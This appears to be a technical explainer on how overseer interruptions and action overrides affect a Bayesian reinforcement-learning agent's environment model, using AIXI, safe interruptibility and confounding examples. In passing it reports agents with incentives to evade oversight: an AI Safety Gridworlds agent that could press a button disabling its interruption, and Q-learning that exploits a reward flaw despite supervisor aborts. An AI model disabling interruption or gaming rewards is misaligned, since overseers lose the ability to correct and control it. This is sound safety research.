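# How overseer interruptions corrupt a Bayesian agent's environment model and percept history

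## What does a Bayesian agent store and learn when an overseer can override it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent chooses actions and receives a numerical reward after each. The agent doesn't know beforehand how the world responds to its actions, so it has to learn this from the record of its past. A Bayesian agent keeps a set of candidate descriptions of the world, each with a weight, and shifts weight towards those that predicted the record well. In many applications, a person or a second program watches the agent and can replace an action before it takes effect. An operator might stop a robot at the edge of a platform, or a filter might block a dangerous command. The world then responds to the replacement, and the agent observes the response. What the agent learns from it depends on what its record contains for that step.

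### The history and the environment

At each time step t the agent sends an action aₜ to the world and gets back a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the alternating sequence of everything sent and received so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ … aₜeₜ. Two functions generate it. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action from the history. An environment ν gives the probability of each possible next percept from the history and the current action, written ν(eₜ | h aₜ), where h stands for the history before step t. These definitions are standard in the theory of general reinforcement learning, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, state them compactly. In their notation the probability of a whole history is a product with one policy factor and one environment factor per step:

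P(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

This set-up is more general than a standard Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here, the environment may respond to something the agent did a thousand steps ago, and it need never return to an earlier situation. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the same generality using hidden states. The world's state determines what happens next, but the agent sees only percepts, so it has to draw inferences from its entire history. When an overseer replaces an action, the replacement can change the hidden state, and a wrong or missing entry in the history can then spoil predictions many steps later.

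### The Bayes mixture and its posterior

The agent does not know the true environment, which the literature calls μ. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, describe the Bayesian way of proceeding without it: the designer fixes a class of possible environments, gives each one a positive prior weight w(ν), and lets the agent predict with the weighted average of them all. This average is the Bayes mixture ξ:

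ξ(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ)

The sum runs over all environments in the class. The double bar separates the percepts, to which the formula assigns a probability, from the actions, which it takes as given. A mixture of environments is itself an environment, so the agent can use ξ as a single model of the world to predict and plan.

Bayes' rule then turns prior weights into posterior weights. After t steps the weight of an environment ν is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to each percept in turn:

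w(ν | a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) ∝ w(ν) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁ … aₜ)

An agent can compute this one step at a time. In Aslanides and colleagues' formulation, the agent multiplies the weight of environment ν by ν(eₜ) / ξ(eₜ) after each new percept, with both probabilities conditioned on the history and the current action. An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture ξ did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept probability zero, its weight becomes zero permanently.

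The policy factors in the earlier product are the same whichever environment is true, so they cancel when the agent normalises the weights and do not appear in this formula. All the evidence about the environment therefore comes from the percepts, and the actions only determine which prediction of ν the agent compares with which percept. The agent takes every aᵢ in the posterior from its recorded history and has no other information about what happened. An override can corrupt this calculation if the recorded action differs from the action that caused the percept, because the agent then compares the percept with what each candidate environment predicts for an action that was not taken.

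### A worked case: the bridge and the road

This invented example is used throughout. Each morning a robot has to deliver a parcel and can try either the bridge or the road. Its percept is either success, with reward 1, or failure, with reward 0. The robot has two hypotheses about the bridge. Under G (good bridge), a crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, and under D (damaged bridge), with probability 0.2. The road succeeds with probability 0.3 under both. The robot assigns each hypothesis a prior probability of 0.5, but G is true. One morning's outcome does not affect another's.

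Before the first morning, the mixture gives a bridge crossing a success probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the robot takes the bridge and succeeds, the update multiplies the weight of G by 0.9 / 0.55 and the weight of D by 0.2 / 0.55, which leaves G with about 0.82 and D with about 0.18. Odds are easier to work with because the mixture in the denominator cancels. The success multiplies the odds for G by 0.9 / 0.2, raising them from 1:1 to 4.5:1. The predicted chance of success on the next crossing rises from 0.55 to about 0.77.

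A failed crossing moves the odds the other way by a larger factor. It multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.8, taking them from 1:1 to 1:8. The predicted chance of success on the bridge falls to about 0.28, slightly below the road's 0.3, so a robot that looked only one morning ahead would switch to the road. The evidence becomes more reliable with more crossings. Nine successes and one failure, the typical result of ten crossings under G, give odds of about 95,000:1 in favour of G.

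A road trip doesn't change the odds, because G and D both give it a success probability of 0.3, so the ratio is 1 whether the trip succeeds or fails. The robot can learn about the bridge only from mornings that its history records as bridge mornings.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayesian agent with the widest possible class of hypotheses. Its mixture contains every computable environment ν, each with a prior weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. Simple environments therefore start with much more weight than complicated ones. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under this mixture, assuming it will keep choosing well after every percept that might follow. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent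 achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these prior weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Veness and colleagues built a computable approximation with a much smaller class of models, but AIXI is mainly used as a theoretical reference point.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it models itself as standing outside its environment, with a policy that no event in the environment can overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons. The formalism therefore uses a single symbol, aₜ, for both the action the agent chose and the action the environment responded to. When an overseer can override the agent, these two actions can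 differ.

### Intended action, executed action and the override rule

The intended action is the one the agent's policy selected, and the executed action is the one that took effect in the world. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what different learning algorithms do when the two can differ. A program called the wrapper sits between the agent and the world. It carries out the overseer's replacements and determines what the agent's history records about them. A designer can change what the history records, and therefore what the agent can infer from what happened, without changing how the replacements are carried out.

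The override rule f describes the first job. It gives the probability f(a′ | a, x) that the wrapper executes action a′ when the agent intends a and the overseer sees x. In the example, when the robot intends to take the bridge, the overseer sends it by road 60% of the time, so f(road | bridge) = 0.6 and f(bridge | bridge) = 0.4. The overseer never overrides an intended road trip, so f(road | road) = 1. For now, the overseer chooses at random with these probabilities, regardless of x. In general, x can include information missing from the agent's history, such as a weather report or a view from a second camera. When it does, the conclusions about several of the records change.

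Published systems differ widely in f. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a program called the Blocker to imitate a human's judgement of which actions in Atari games are catastrophic. In Pong it replaced every blocked action with "Up". In Space Invaders it removed only the "Fire" component of the agent's action, so the replacement depended on what the agent had intended. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) survey wrappers with formal safety guarantees. One type, action replacement, uses a verification function to check the intended action. If the check fails, the wrapper executes either a randomly drawn verified safe action or the output of a failsafe controller, which may be a human. Another type, action projection, executes the safe action closest to the intended one.

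Some interventions do not fit the rule because the wrapper also alters the percept. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a protocol program that blocks a catastrophic action before it reaches the world, then gives the agent its unchanged state and an extreme negative reward that no event in the world produced. Saunders and colleagues did something similar in the game Road Runner, where the agent received a penalty for a blocked action and had to choose again. An agent under such a wrapper learns partly from invented percepts, which is a separate problem. An override as defined here changes only the action, and the percept that follows is the world's real response to the executed action.

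Langlois and Everitt's framework allows the replacement to depend on the agent's entire policy, not just on a single action. In one of their experiments, a supervisor first simulates the policy on a practice task and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. The rule f covers this case only if x includes the policy itself.

### Orseau and Armstrong's interruption operator

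*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) presents the best-known formal model of overrides. Its main example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it in. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors than the designer intended, because from its perspective the human's interventions are part of the task. To avoid this, Orseau and Armstrong leave the observations unchanged and treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour.

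Their interruption scheme has three components. The initiation function I assigns to each history h a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the situation calls for an interruption. It might be high when the robot is at the verge of a cliff, or when an authorised operator has sent a signal. The bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, scales this number down, so that an interruption begins with probability θₜ · I(h). They let θₜ rise towards 1 over time, for reasons to do with exploration. The interruption policy π^INT selects the actions during an interruption, for example backing away from the cliff. The interruption operator combines these with the base policy π, the policy the agent follows when nobody interrupts it:

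INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) · π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h)

The result is a single policy for the interruptible agent, which outputs the executed action. Orseau and Armstrong stress that I and θₜ model how likely the agent is to be interrupted once the button has been pressed, not how likely a human is to press it, so the two belong to the agent and not to the environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act optimally as if no further interruption will come. This property depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the operator.

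Their operator is a special case of the override rule in which, with probability θₜ I(h), f ignores the intended action and draws a replacement from π^INT, and otherwise lets the intended action through. The bridge example fits this form with θₜ I(h) = 0.6 every morning and an interruption policy that always takes the road. The probability that the robot crosses the bridge is then 0.4 times the probability that it intends to, as before. The one difference is that, under the operator, an interruption can also fall on a morning when the robot had already chosen the road, in which case it changes nothing.

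The Space Invaders wrapper does not fit the interruption operator, whose fixed interruption policy draws an action regardless of what the agent intended. The wrapper's output depends on the intended action, because in the same situation it turns "left and fire" into "left" and "right and fire" into "right". Results proved for the operator therefore do not automatically apply to every wrapper in use.

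### Five ways to record an overridden step

Suppose the robot intends to take the bridge, but the overseer sends it by road and the delivery succeeds. The table lists five options for what the wrapper records in the history, if anything, and shows how each affects the odds for G when the robot applies the posterior formula with its two hypotheses unchanged.

| Record | Entry for that morning | Factor on the odds for G |
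|---|---|---|
| Executed action, unmarked | road, success | 1 |
| Intended action, unmarked | bridge, success | 4.5 |
| Step hidden | no entry; the next morning follows directly on the previous one | 1 |
| Step discarded from the data | the morning stays as context but does not count as evidence | 1 |
| Both actions with a label | intended bridge, executed road, overridden, success | depends on what G and D predict for labelled steps |

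The first record contains the actions actually taken. It can be sound because the posterior takes actions as given, regardless of who chose them. Orseau and Armstrong's framework uses this record. The history contains the action drawn from the interruptible policy, so an interruption looks like the agent's own decision to behave differently. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, and the version Langlois and Everitt analyse also observes the action actually taken.

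Under the second record, the same road trip raises the odds for G to 4.5:1, although the robot never drove onto the bridge. The conclusion happens to be true here, but the evidence for it is spurious, and a failed road trip would have counted just as spuriously against G. Whether the record is a mistake depends on what the designer wants the agent to model. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent that observes its action as it was before the modification can treat the modification as part of how the world works.

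Hiding a step and discarding it have the same effect in the bridge example because the mornings are independent, but in most environments the effects differ. A hidden step is missing from the agent's history, so the agent makes every later prediction from an incomplete record. If the road trip had drained the battery, the robot would find the charge lower the next morning with nothing in its history to explain it. A discarded step stays in the history, so the agent can still use the trip to predict what comes later, but it omits the factor for that one percept from the product that makes up the posterior. Designers can also discard more than the single step, up to the whole run in which the override occurred. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is itself likely to introduce a bias.

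The labelled record holds the most information, and it is the only one of the five that shows the agent both what it chose and what was done. But G and D as defined above do not cover an entry with two actions and a mark, so the designer has to extend them, for instance by having both predict the percept from the executed action alone. With that extension, the successful road trip leaves the odds unchanged. Krasowski and colleagues describe a comparable choice in safe reinforcement learning, where the learning algorithm may receive the agent's own action, the safe action that replaced it, or both. In their experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, training improved when the wrapper also subtracted a penalty from the reward at each intervention. Such a penalty adds information about the override to the percept, but the reward then no longer comes from the environment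 alone.

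## Does recording the executed action keep the environment model correct?

Suppose a history lists the executed actions but doesn't mark which ones the overseer chose. This omission is harmless for a Bayesian agent if the recorded action is the one that took effect and the overseer's choice depends only on the agent's history and independent chance. Careful logging usually ensures the first condition. The second fails whenever the overseer sees something relevant that the agent cannot see, which is often the reason for having an overseer.

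### Why it does not matter who chose the action

Suppose the agent intends action a with probability π(a | h), and the wrapper then executes a′ with probability f(a′ | a, h), so that the overseer sees only the intended action and the history. Summing over the intended actions gives the probability of the executed one:

π_f(a′ | h) = Σ π(a | h) · f(a′ | a, h)

The environment does not appear in this formula. The probability of the whole record is therefore a product of π_f factors and environment factors, as it is for an agent that nobody overrides, but with π_f in place of π. The π_f factors are the same for every environment, so they cancel from the posterior as the π factors did. The posterior formula therefore keeps the same form, with the executed actions in it.

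The agent can compute the posterior without knowing f, or even that an overseer exists. Uncertainty about the overseer doesn't change the posterior, provided the agent's prior beliefs about the overseer and the world are independent of each other. Wyeth and Hutter prove a matching result for agents that also assign probabilities to their own actions. If the prior weight of each policy-environment pair is a policy weight times an environment weight, the environment part of the mixture is the ordinary Bayes mixture, up to a constant factor.

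In the AIXI literature, the posterior has no action factors because an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) derives the same posterior from causal reasoning. It treats every action as an intervention, a value set from outside the system that is no evidence about the system's hidden causes, and so multiplies only the probabilities of the observations. Leaving out the action factors is correct when they would have cancelled anyway, but the formula also leaves them out when they would not have cancelled, as in the ice example below.

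Convergence also still holds when the overseer interrupts. The mixture ξ assigns every history at least w(μ) times the probability that the true environment μ assigns it, whatever policy produced the actions. According to the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a predictor with this property comes to hold correct beliefs about how the sequence will continue, and its total expected shortfall in log-probability against the true distribution stays below a constant. For the robot with its two hypotheses about the bridge, that constant is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69, regardless of how many mornings pass or how often the overseer steps in. The guarantee covers only the sequence that the executed actions generate, so predictions about actions that are never executed can stay wrong.

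### The bridge example with random overrides

The robot intends to take the bridge on 50 mornings. The overseer sends it by road 60% of the time, at random, so on average 20 crossings take place. If G is true, the natural logarithm of the odds for G grows with each crossing by an average of

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.15

One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Twenty crossings add about 22.9 nats, which raises the odds from even to roughly nine billion to one. The 30 road trips add nothing. The overrides also add nothing, because the overseer steps in with probability 0.6 whether the bridge is good or damaged.

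Without an overseer, the robot would have made 50 crossings and gathered about 57 nats of evidence. Random overrides therefore slow its learning to 40% of the normal rate but don't change which hypothesis the evidence favors. The robot needs 25 attempts on average to collect the evidence of ten crossings.

### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong built their framework so that this argument applies. Their interruption operator meets the second condition because the initiation function I depends only on the history, and the wrapper samples interruptions independently at each step. An ordinary agent with a different policy could therefore have produced the same interrupted history, and the Bayes mixture learns from it as it does from any other.

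In their warehouse robot example, carrying a box in from outside earns a reward of 1, and a shutdown in the rain earns 0. If the shutdown is recorded as something that happens to the robot while it carries boxes, the average reward for carrying falls to 0.5. If it is recorded as the robot's own action, the zeros count towards shutting down and the estimate for carrying stays at 1.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for reinforcement-learning agents, built interruption into the environment instead of overriding the agent's action. Their agent walks through a warehouse towards a goal worth 50 points and passes a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it. If stopped, it stays there until the episode ends and loses a point at every step. The agent keeps sending moves, but they have no effect, so it learns the stop as part of the environment.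 A button on a longer path disables the mechanism, and an agent that maximises reward has reason to press it. Leike and colleagues describe overriding the action as a proposed solution, because algorithms such as Q-learning can learn the value of one policy from data that another policy generated.

Langlois and Everitt extend the result for Q-learning to wrappers that respond to the agent's whole policy. They prove that Q-learning, when it observes executed actions, converges to the action values of the environment without any overrides, provided every action is executed infinitely often in every state. In their experiment with a supervisor who simulates the agent first, completing the real task gave a reward of 2, exploiting the flaw in the reward gave 3, and an abort carried a penalty of 3. Q-learning settled on the exploit in all 100 training runs, although the supervisor regularly aborted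 it. The values it learned are correct for an environment without the supervisor. Q-learning is not Bayesian, but it benefits, as a Bayesian agent does, from a record that links each outcome to the action that produced it.

### When the recorded action is not the one that took effect

Ordinary faults can make the logged action differ from the executed one. A wrapper may log the command it sent while a jammed steering column takes the robot elsewhere, or a later filter may change the action again. Suppose trips succeed with probability 0.9 by bridge and 0.3 by road, and the robot actually took the road on one in five of the trips logged as bridge trips. The logged success rate for the bridge is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and a robot that estimates the rate from its history will settle on 0.78 instead of 0.9, however long it learns.

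Research on this fault is recent. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) study offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of past data, when the data contain only a noisy stand-in for each action. They show that a policy's value can still be recovered if the next state gives a further clue to the action. In the robot's case, the mileage at the end of the morning might reveal which route it took. Their estimator worked in simulations, and they also applied it to hospital data on sepsis treatment. To their knowledge, no earlier work had addressed offline reinforcement learning with hidden actions.

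### What the overseer may know

The second condition allows an overseer to act on information missing from the agent's history, as long as that information has no bearing on the percept. For example, a supervisor who overrides more often on Mondays does not corrupt the model if the bridge is the same on Mondays as on other days. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) state the requirement as conditional independence between the action and the hidden state of the world, given the history. Data that meet this requirement give the same environment model whichever policy collected them. The paper suggests that recordings of people playing Atari games probably qualify, because a human player sees and hears what the learning agent would and has no access to the machine's internal state.

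An overseer who knows which hypothesis is true is a borderline case. For example, an inspector who has examined the bridge might override 60% of attempts if it is good and 90% if it is damaged. The override factors then differ between G and D, so they no longer cancel. A robot that ignores them still learns correctly from its crossings, because a crossing of a good bridge succeeds with probability 0.9 whoever allowed it, but it misses the evidence in the inspector's decisions. Each attempt the inspector lets through would have multiplied the odds for G by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each override by 0.6 / 0.9. Over ten typical attempts under G, with four let through and six overridden, the combined factor is about 22.

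Interruptions do real damage when the overseer responds to something the agent cannot see that changes from step to step and affects the outcome. Statisticians call the resulting bias confounding. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), which examines sequence models used for control, similarly concludes that a model that treats actions as evidence makes errors when there are hidden confounders, but not otherwise.

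### The ice example

Suppose the bridge is now icy on half of all mornings. Crossing it succeeds with probability 0.9 when it is dry and 0.1 when it is icy, and taking the road succeeds with probability 0.6 in any weather. Only the overseer can see the ice. It overrides every attempt to cross on an icy morning and no other attempts.

The robot's history is accurate, but every crossing in it took place on a dry morning, so the recorded success rate is 0.9. Without an overseer, the robot would cross in all conditions and succeed at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. It would then do better on the road, but based on its model, it prefers the bridge by a wide margin.

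| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Crossings in the robot's history | 0.9 |
| Bridge every morning, no overseer | 0.5 |
| Road every morning | 0.6 |
| Intending the bridge every morning, overseer present | 0.75 |

The last row shows why the mistake can go unnoticed. Under supervision, a robot that always intends to take the bridge crosses it on dry mornings and goes by road on icy ones, so it succeeds at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Its preference for the bridge is right while the overseer is present, but lowers the success rate to 0.5 once the overseer leaves.

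More data will not help. Recorded crossings succeed with probability 0.9, but an unsupervised robot would find that crossings succeed with probability 0.5. Each recorded crossing adds on average 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats in favour of 0.9 over 0.5. Fifty attempts yield about 25 crossings, which put the odds at roughly 10,000:1 against 0.5, the answer the unsupervised robot needs.

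A wider class of environments, even AIXI's, does not solve this either. The class may well contain an environment with hidden ice on half the mornings and the correct success rates for dry and icy crossings. But an environment takes the action as an input, so this one treats the morning of each crossing as icy with probability 0.5 and predicts success with probability 0.5. It loses weight to the simpler environment that always predicts success with probability 0.9.

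Orseau and Armstrong's formalism excludes the ice overseer because their initiation function can depend only on the history. Their warehouse example is less clear, because a human intervenes when it rains. If the robot can sense the rain, the condition holds. If it can't, and rain also makes carrying boxes less successful, then its record of dry trips overstates its success rate, just as the record of dry crossings does.

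### Modelling the overseer

The repair has two parts. The agent needs hypotheses that include the hidden variable, and each has to state how the overseer responds to it. Writing s for the hidden state, the probability of an executed action and its percept, given the intended action a, becomes:

P(a′, e | h, a) = Σ ν(s | h) · f(a′ | a, s) · ν(e | s, a′)

The override rule f is now inside the sum over s, so it cannot cancel. For an attempt that ends in a successful crossing, the sum is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 for dry mornings plus 0.5 × 0 × 0.1 for icy ones, or 0.45. The agent crosses on half of its attempts, so the hypothesis predicts success in 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 of crossings, which matches the record. To predict the success rate without the overseer, the agent removes f from the same hypothesis and averages over the weather again, which gives 0.5.

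A correct model of the environment may therefore require a model of the overseer. This weakens one advantage of recording the executed action, which was that the agent could learn about the world while ignoring the overseer.

Even the full model cannot learn the 0.1 success rate for icy crossings from the history, because the robot never makes one. Gasse and colleagues derive limits on what confounded data alone can establish. For a single decision, the success rate of an action chosen without the hidden information is at least the share of cases in which the observed agent took that action and succeeded, and at most that share plus the share in which the agent did something else. For the icy bridge, the limits are 0.45 and 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. The road's success rate of 0.6 lies between them, so the better route for an unsupervised robot cannot be determined from the history alone. The plain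 Bayes mixture nevertheless assigns the bridge a success rate of 0.9 with near certainty.

If the overseer told the robot afterwards which mornings had been icy, the robot could estimate success separately for dry and icy crossings and weight each estimate by how often that weather occurs. This requires some crossings in both kinds of weather. In the example, the robot would learn only that its estimate of 0.9 applies to dry mornings, which might be enough to make it cautious.

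### Combining supervised and unsupervised data

Gasse and colleagues built and tested a learner that models the overseer's part in producing the data. Their main example is a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind learner should press A, which works 60% of the time, rather than B, which works 40% of the time. The learner watches someone who can see the light and who presses A 90% of the time when it is red and 40% of the time when it is green. Among the observed presses, A opens the door 77% of the time and B 80%, so a learner that expects the same rates from its own presses will wrongly choose B. The limits described above put A's success rate between 54% and 84% and B's between 24% and 94%. If the learner then tries each button ten times and each works five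 times, it can raise its estimate for A from 50% to 54%, because the observations rule out anything lower.

Their method marks each episode as observational, meaning that the observed agent may have used hidden information, or interventional, meaning that the learner chose on the basis of its own history. It then fits one model to both sets of episodes. The model treats the hidden variable, its changes over time and its effect on the percepts as the same in both sets, but the choice of action may depend on the hidden variable only in the observational set. To plan, the learner sets aside the fitted policy of the observed agent and predicts with the rest of the model. The method uses maximum likelihood and does not compute a posterior over environments, but it has the same structure as the repaired formula.

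For an overridden agent, interventional data would have to come from mornings without an overseer or mornings when the overrides were random. The ice overseer let attempts through because the bridge was dry, so the attempts it watched and let through do not qualify, even though the robot chose them.

The experiments used the door problem and a second toy problem, the tiger task, which lasted 50 steps. In the tiger task, the agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. It loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the treasure's. It can also listen, which loses one point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The learner received 512 observational samples and a growing number of interventional ones, up to 512 for the door problem and 8,192 for the tiger task. Gasse and colleagues compared their method with learning from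 interventional data alone and with naively pooling the observational and interventional data, using ten random seeds. When the observed agent was good but made some mistakes, their method needed fewer interventional samples than either alternative to reach an accurate model and a high reward on both tasks.

Further tests used other observed agents, with six policies for each task. In the tiger task, one observed agent never opened the wrong door, which makes it the closest match to a competent overseer who prevents every disaster. The pooled data then contained almost no encounters with the tiger, and the naive learner became far too willing to open doors. The new method made the same mistake when it had only one, two or four interventional episodes, but with more it corrected the mistake and converged faster than the learner without observational data. When the observed agent acted at random,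 there was no confounding to remove, so naive pooling learned fastest in the tiger task, and the new method's extra machinery was a handicap while interventional samples were few. With a very bad observed agent, the new method had a more accurate model but at first earned less reward than naive pooling, whose pessimism kept it from opening doors. The main text's claim that the new method matches or beats the others in every case somewhat overstates these results.

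Both problems are tiny, and the learner stored its model as probability tables with 32 possible hidden values. Gasse and colleagues acknowledge that learning the hidden variable adds its own difficulty. They also note that without any interventional data, the learner generally cannot learn the correct model unless the designer makes further assumptions.

### Later work on confounded data

Much of the later work looks for assumptions that make up for the missing data. One approach uses a proxy, an observable variable correlated with the hidden one, as a thermometer reading is with ice. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) treats data from a decision-maker whose policy depended on an unrecorded context. It builds a substitute model suitable for planning by averaging the transitions over that policy and using proxies to reconstruct the expected reward. The reconstruction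 relies on an invertibility assumption, which requires the proxies to carry enough information about the context.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests proxies in three simulated one-step decision problems. The policy that collected the data acted on a biased estimate of a hidden quantity, while the learner could use a proxy, which was a noisy but unbiased estimate of the same quantity. A policy that used the proxy earned about 65% more reward than a standard policy that ignored it. The proxy helps correct the bias in the old data, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the proxy also gives the policy useful information about the current situation, which would raise its reward even if the data had no bias.

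There is a practical reason to expect this problem in robotics. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that engineers often collect training data in controlled settings with better sensors than the deployed robot will have. The recorded decisions then depend on measurements the robot cannot make. The same mismatch occurs when an overseer acts on images from a second camera that the agent cannot see.

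*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) takes another approach, using instrumental variables for confounded offline data and for imitation learning. An instrument influences which action is taken, is independent of the hidden variable, and affects the outcome only through the action. An overseer could create one by letting the robot go wherever it intends, without checking for ice, on a randomly chosen tenth of mornings. If the robot knows which mornings these were, it can estimate the unsupervised success rate of 0.5 from its crossings on them. The drawback is that out of 100 attempts, about five would be unsupervised crossings on ice, and four or five of those would fail.

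## Does recording the intended action make the agent learn the overseer?

When the wrapper records intended actions, the history contains the action the agent selected and what happened next, but not the action it actually took. The bridge robot can still learn the combined effect of the bridge and the overseer on how its mornings turn out. Whether it also comes to believe that an overseer exists depends on its initial hypotheses and its percepts.

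### The overseen environment

For a single step, the probability of a percept after an intended action a is an average over the actions the wrapper might execute:

μ_f(e | a) = Σ f(a′ | a) · μ(e | a′)

At the bridge example's 60% override rate, an agent that intends to take the bridge succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, and one that intends to take the road still succeeds with probability 0.3.

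Over many steps, the sum has to run over whole sequences of executed actions, because an action from last week can still affect the world today:

μ_f(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = Σ f(a′₁ | a₁) · μ(e₁ | a′₁) · f(a′₂ | a₂, a′₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a′₁e₁a′₂) · …

This is the overseen environment. If road trips drain the battery, a low charge on Tuesday suggests that the overseer sent the robot by road on Monday. The formula allows for this, because only the sequences with a road trip on Monday make a low charge on Tuesday likely.

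In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) calls f an action corruption function because his main concern is faults in the agent's own hardware. He defined μ_f in an earlier post about AIXI. There he compared the situation to playing a video game while a friend in another room sometimes changes the player's button presses, which makes the friend part of the game from the player's point of view.

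μ_f gives the probability of each percept from the history and the current intended action, so it is an environment in the ordinary sense. The agent can apply Bayes' rule to it without any change. The policy factors still cancel, because the agent selects its intended action from its own history.

For the same reason, recording intended actions avoids the confounding in the ice example, at least while the overseer is present. The robot can't see the ice, so its intention to cross is independent of the ice. If it always intends to cross the bridge, its history shows a success rate of 0.75, which is the correct rate for a supervised robot. The robot can't learn the unsupervised rate of 0.5 from this record or from the record of executed actions.

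### How fast the agent learns it

The bound on prediction error from the previous section holds here with μ_f in place of μ. If w is the prior weight of μ_f, the log-ratio between the probabilities that μ_f and the mixture give a whole sequence is at most ln(1/w). Splitting it into one term per percept and taking expected values under μ_f gives:

Σ E[ ln( μ_f(eₜ | h aₜ) / ξ(eₜ | h aₜ) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w)

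Each term on the left is the expected relative entropy at one step, which measures how far the mixture's prediction is from the true one and is zero only when they agree. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives the bound for sequences without actions. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) adapt the derivation to agents and show that the bound holds for every sequence of actions.

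Under AIXI's prior, the bound is K(μ_f) · ln 2. A program for μ_f can combine a program for μ and a program for f with a short piece of extra code. An override rule that takes 100 bits to describe therefore raises the bound by about 69 nats over the agent's lifetime, or less than 0.0001 nats per step over a million steps. But the agent may make most of its errors in the eleventh year if the overseer first intervenes after ten years.

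A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and a full description of a human operator would be vastly longer. The theorem that Veness and colleagues prove has a second term that makes this less of a problem. It bounds the total squared error of the predictions by the smallest value, over all environments ρ in the class, of

ln(1/w_ρ) + D(μ_f ‖ ρ)

where D is the relative entropy between the true environment and ρ over the whole sequence. An agent can therefore predict well with a short, rough description of the overseer. Suppose a rough rule takes 20 bits and misses the truth by 0.01 nats per morning, while an exact description takes 1,000 bits. The rough rule gives the lower bound for the first 68,000 mornings, or about 186 years.

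These results assume that the agent computes the mixture exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that only approximate a mixture, as a trained neural network does. It shows that if a predictor's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by a total of η, its error in an environment of prior weight w can grow by an amount of order η/w. Adding 100 bits to the environment's description multiplies this term by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but raises the exact mixture's bound by only 69 nats.

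Their proof uses a sequence whose opening the mixture considers very unlikely. A predictor can be useless after that opening with almost no increase in its average loss, but the environment that produces the sequence produces that opening every time. The result covers sequences without actions, so it applies to overseers only by analogy. It suggests that a trained agent could do well on average but predict poorly under an elaborate and unusual override rule. Li and Teng also prove that the extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments drawn from the prior. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the total error is of order log C + Cη. A designer who expects overrides can therefore reduce the problem by training on overseen environments.

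### A robot with no hypothesis about overrides

Suppose the robot's class contains only G and D, with their success rates of 0.9 and 0.2, and the robot applies both to its intended actions. While the robot keeps intending the bridge, the logarithm of the odds for G changes on average by

0.54 · ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.46 · ln(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ −0.14

nats per attempt. The robot converges on D, although the bridge is good. Both hypotheses are wrong about the overseen environment, and D wins because it is the closer of the two in relative entropy, at 0.282 nats per attempt against 0.426 for G.

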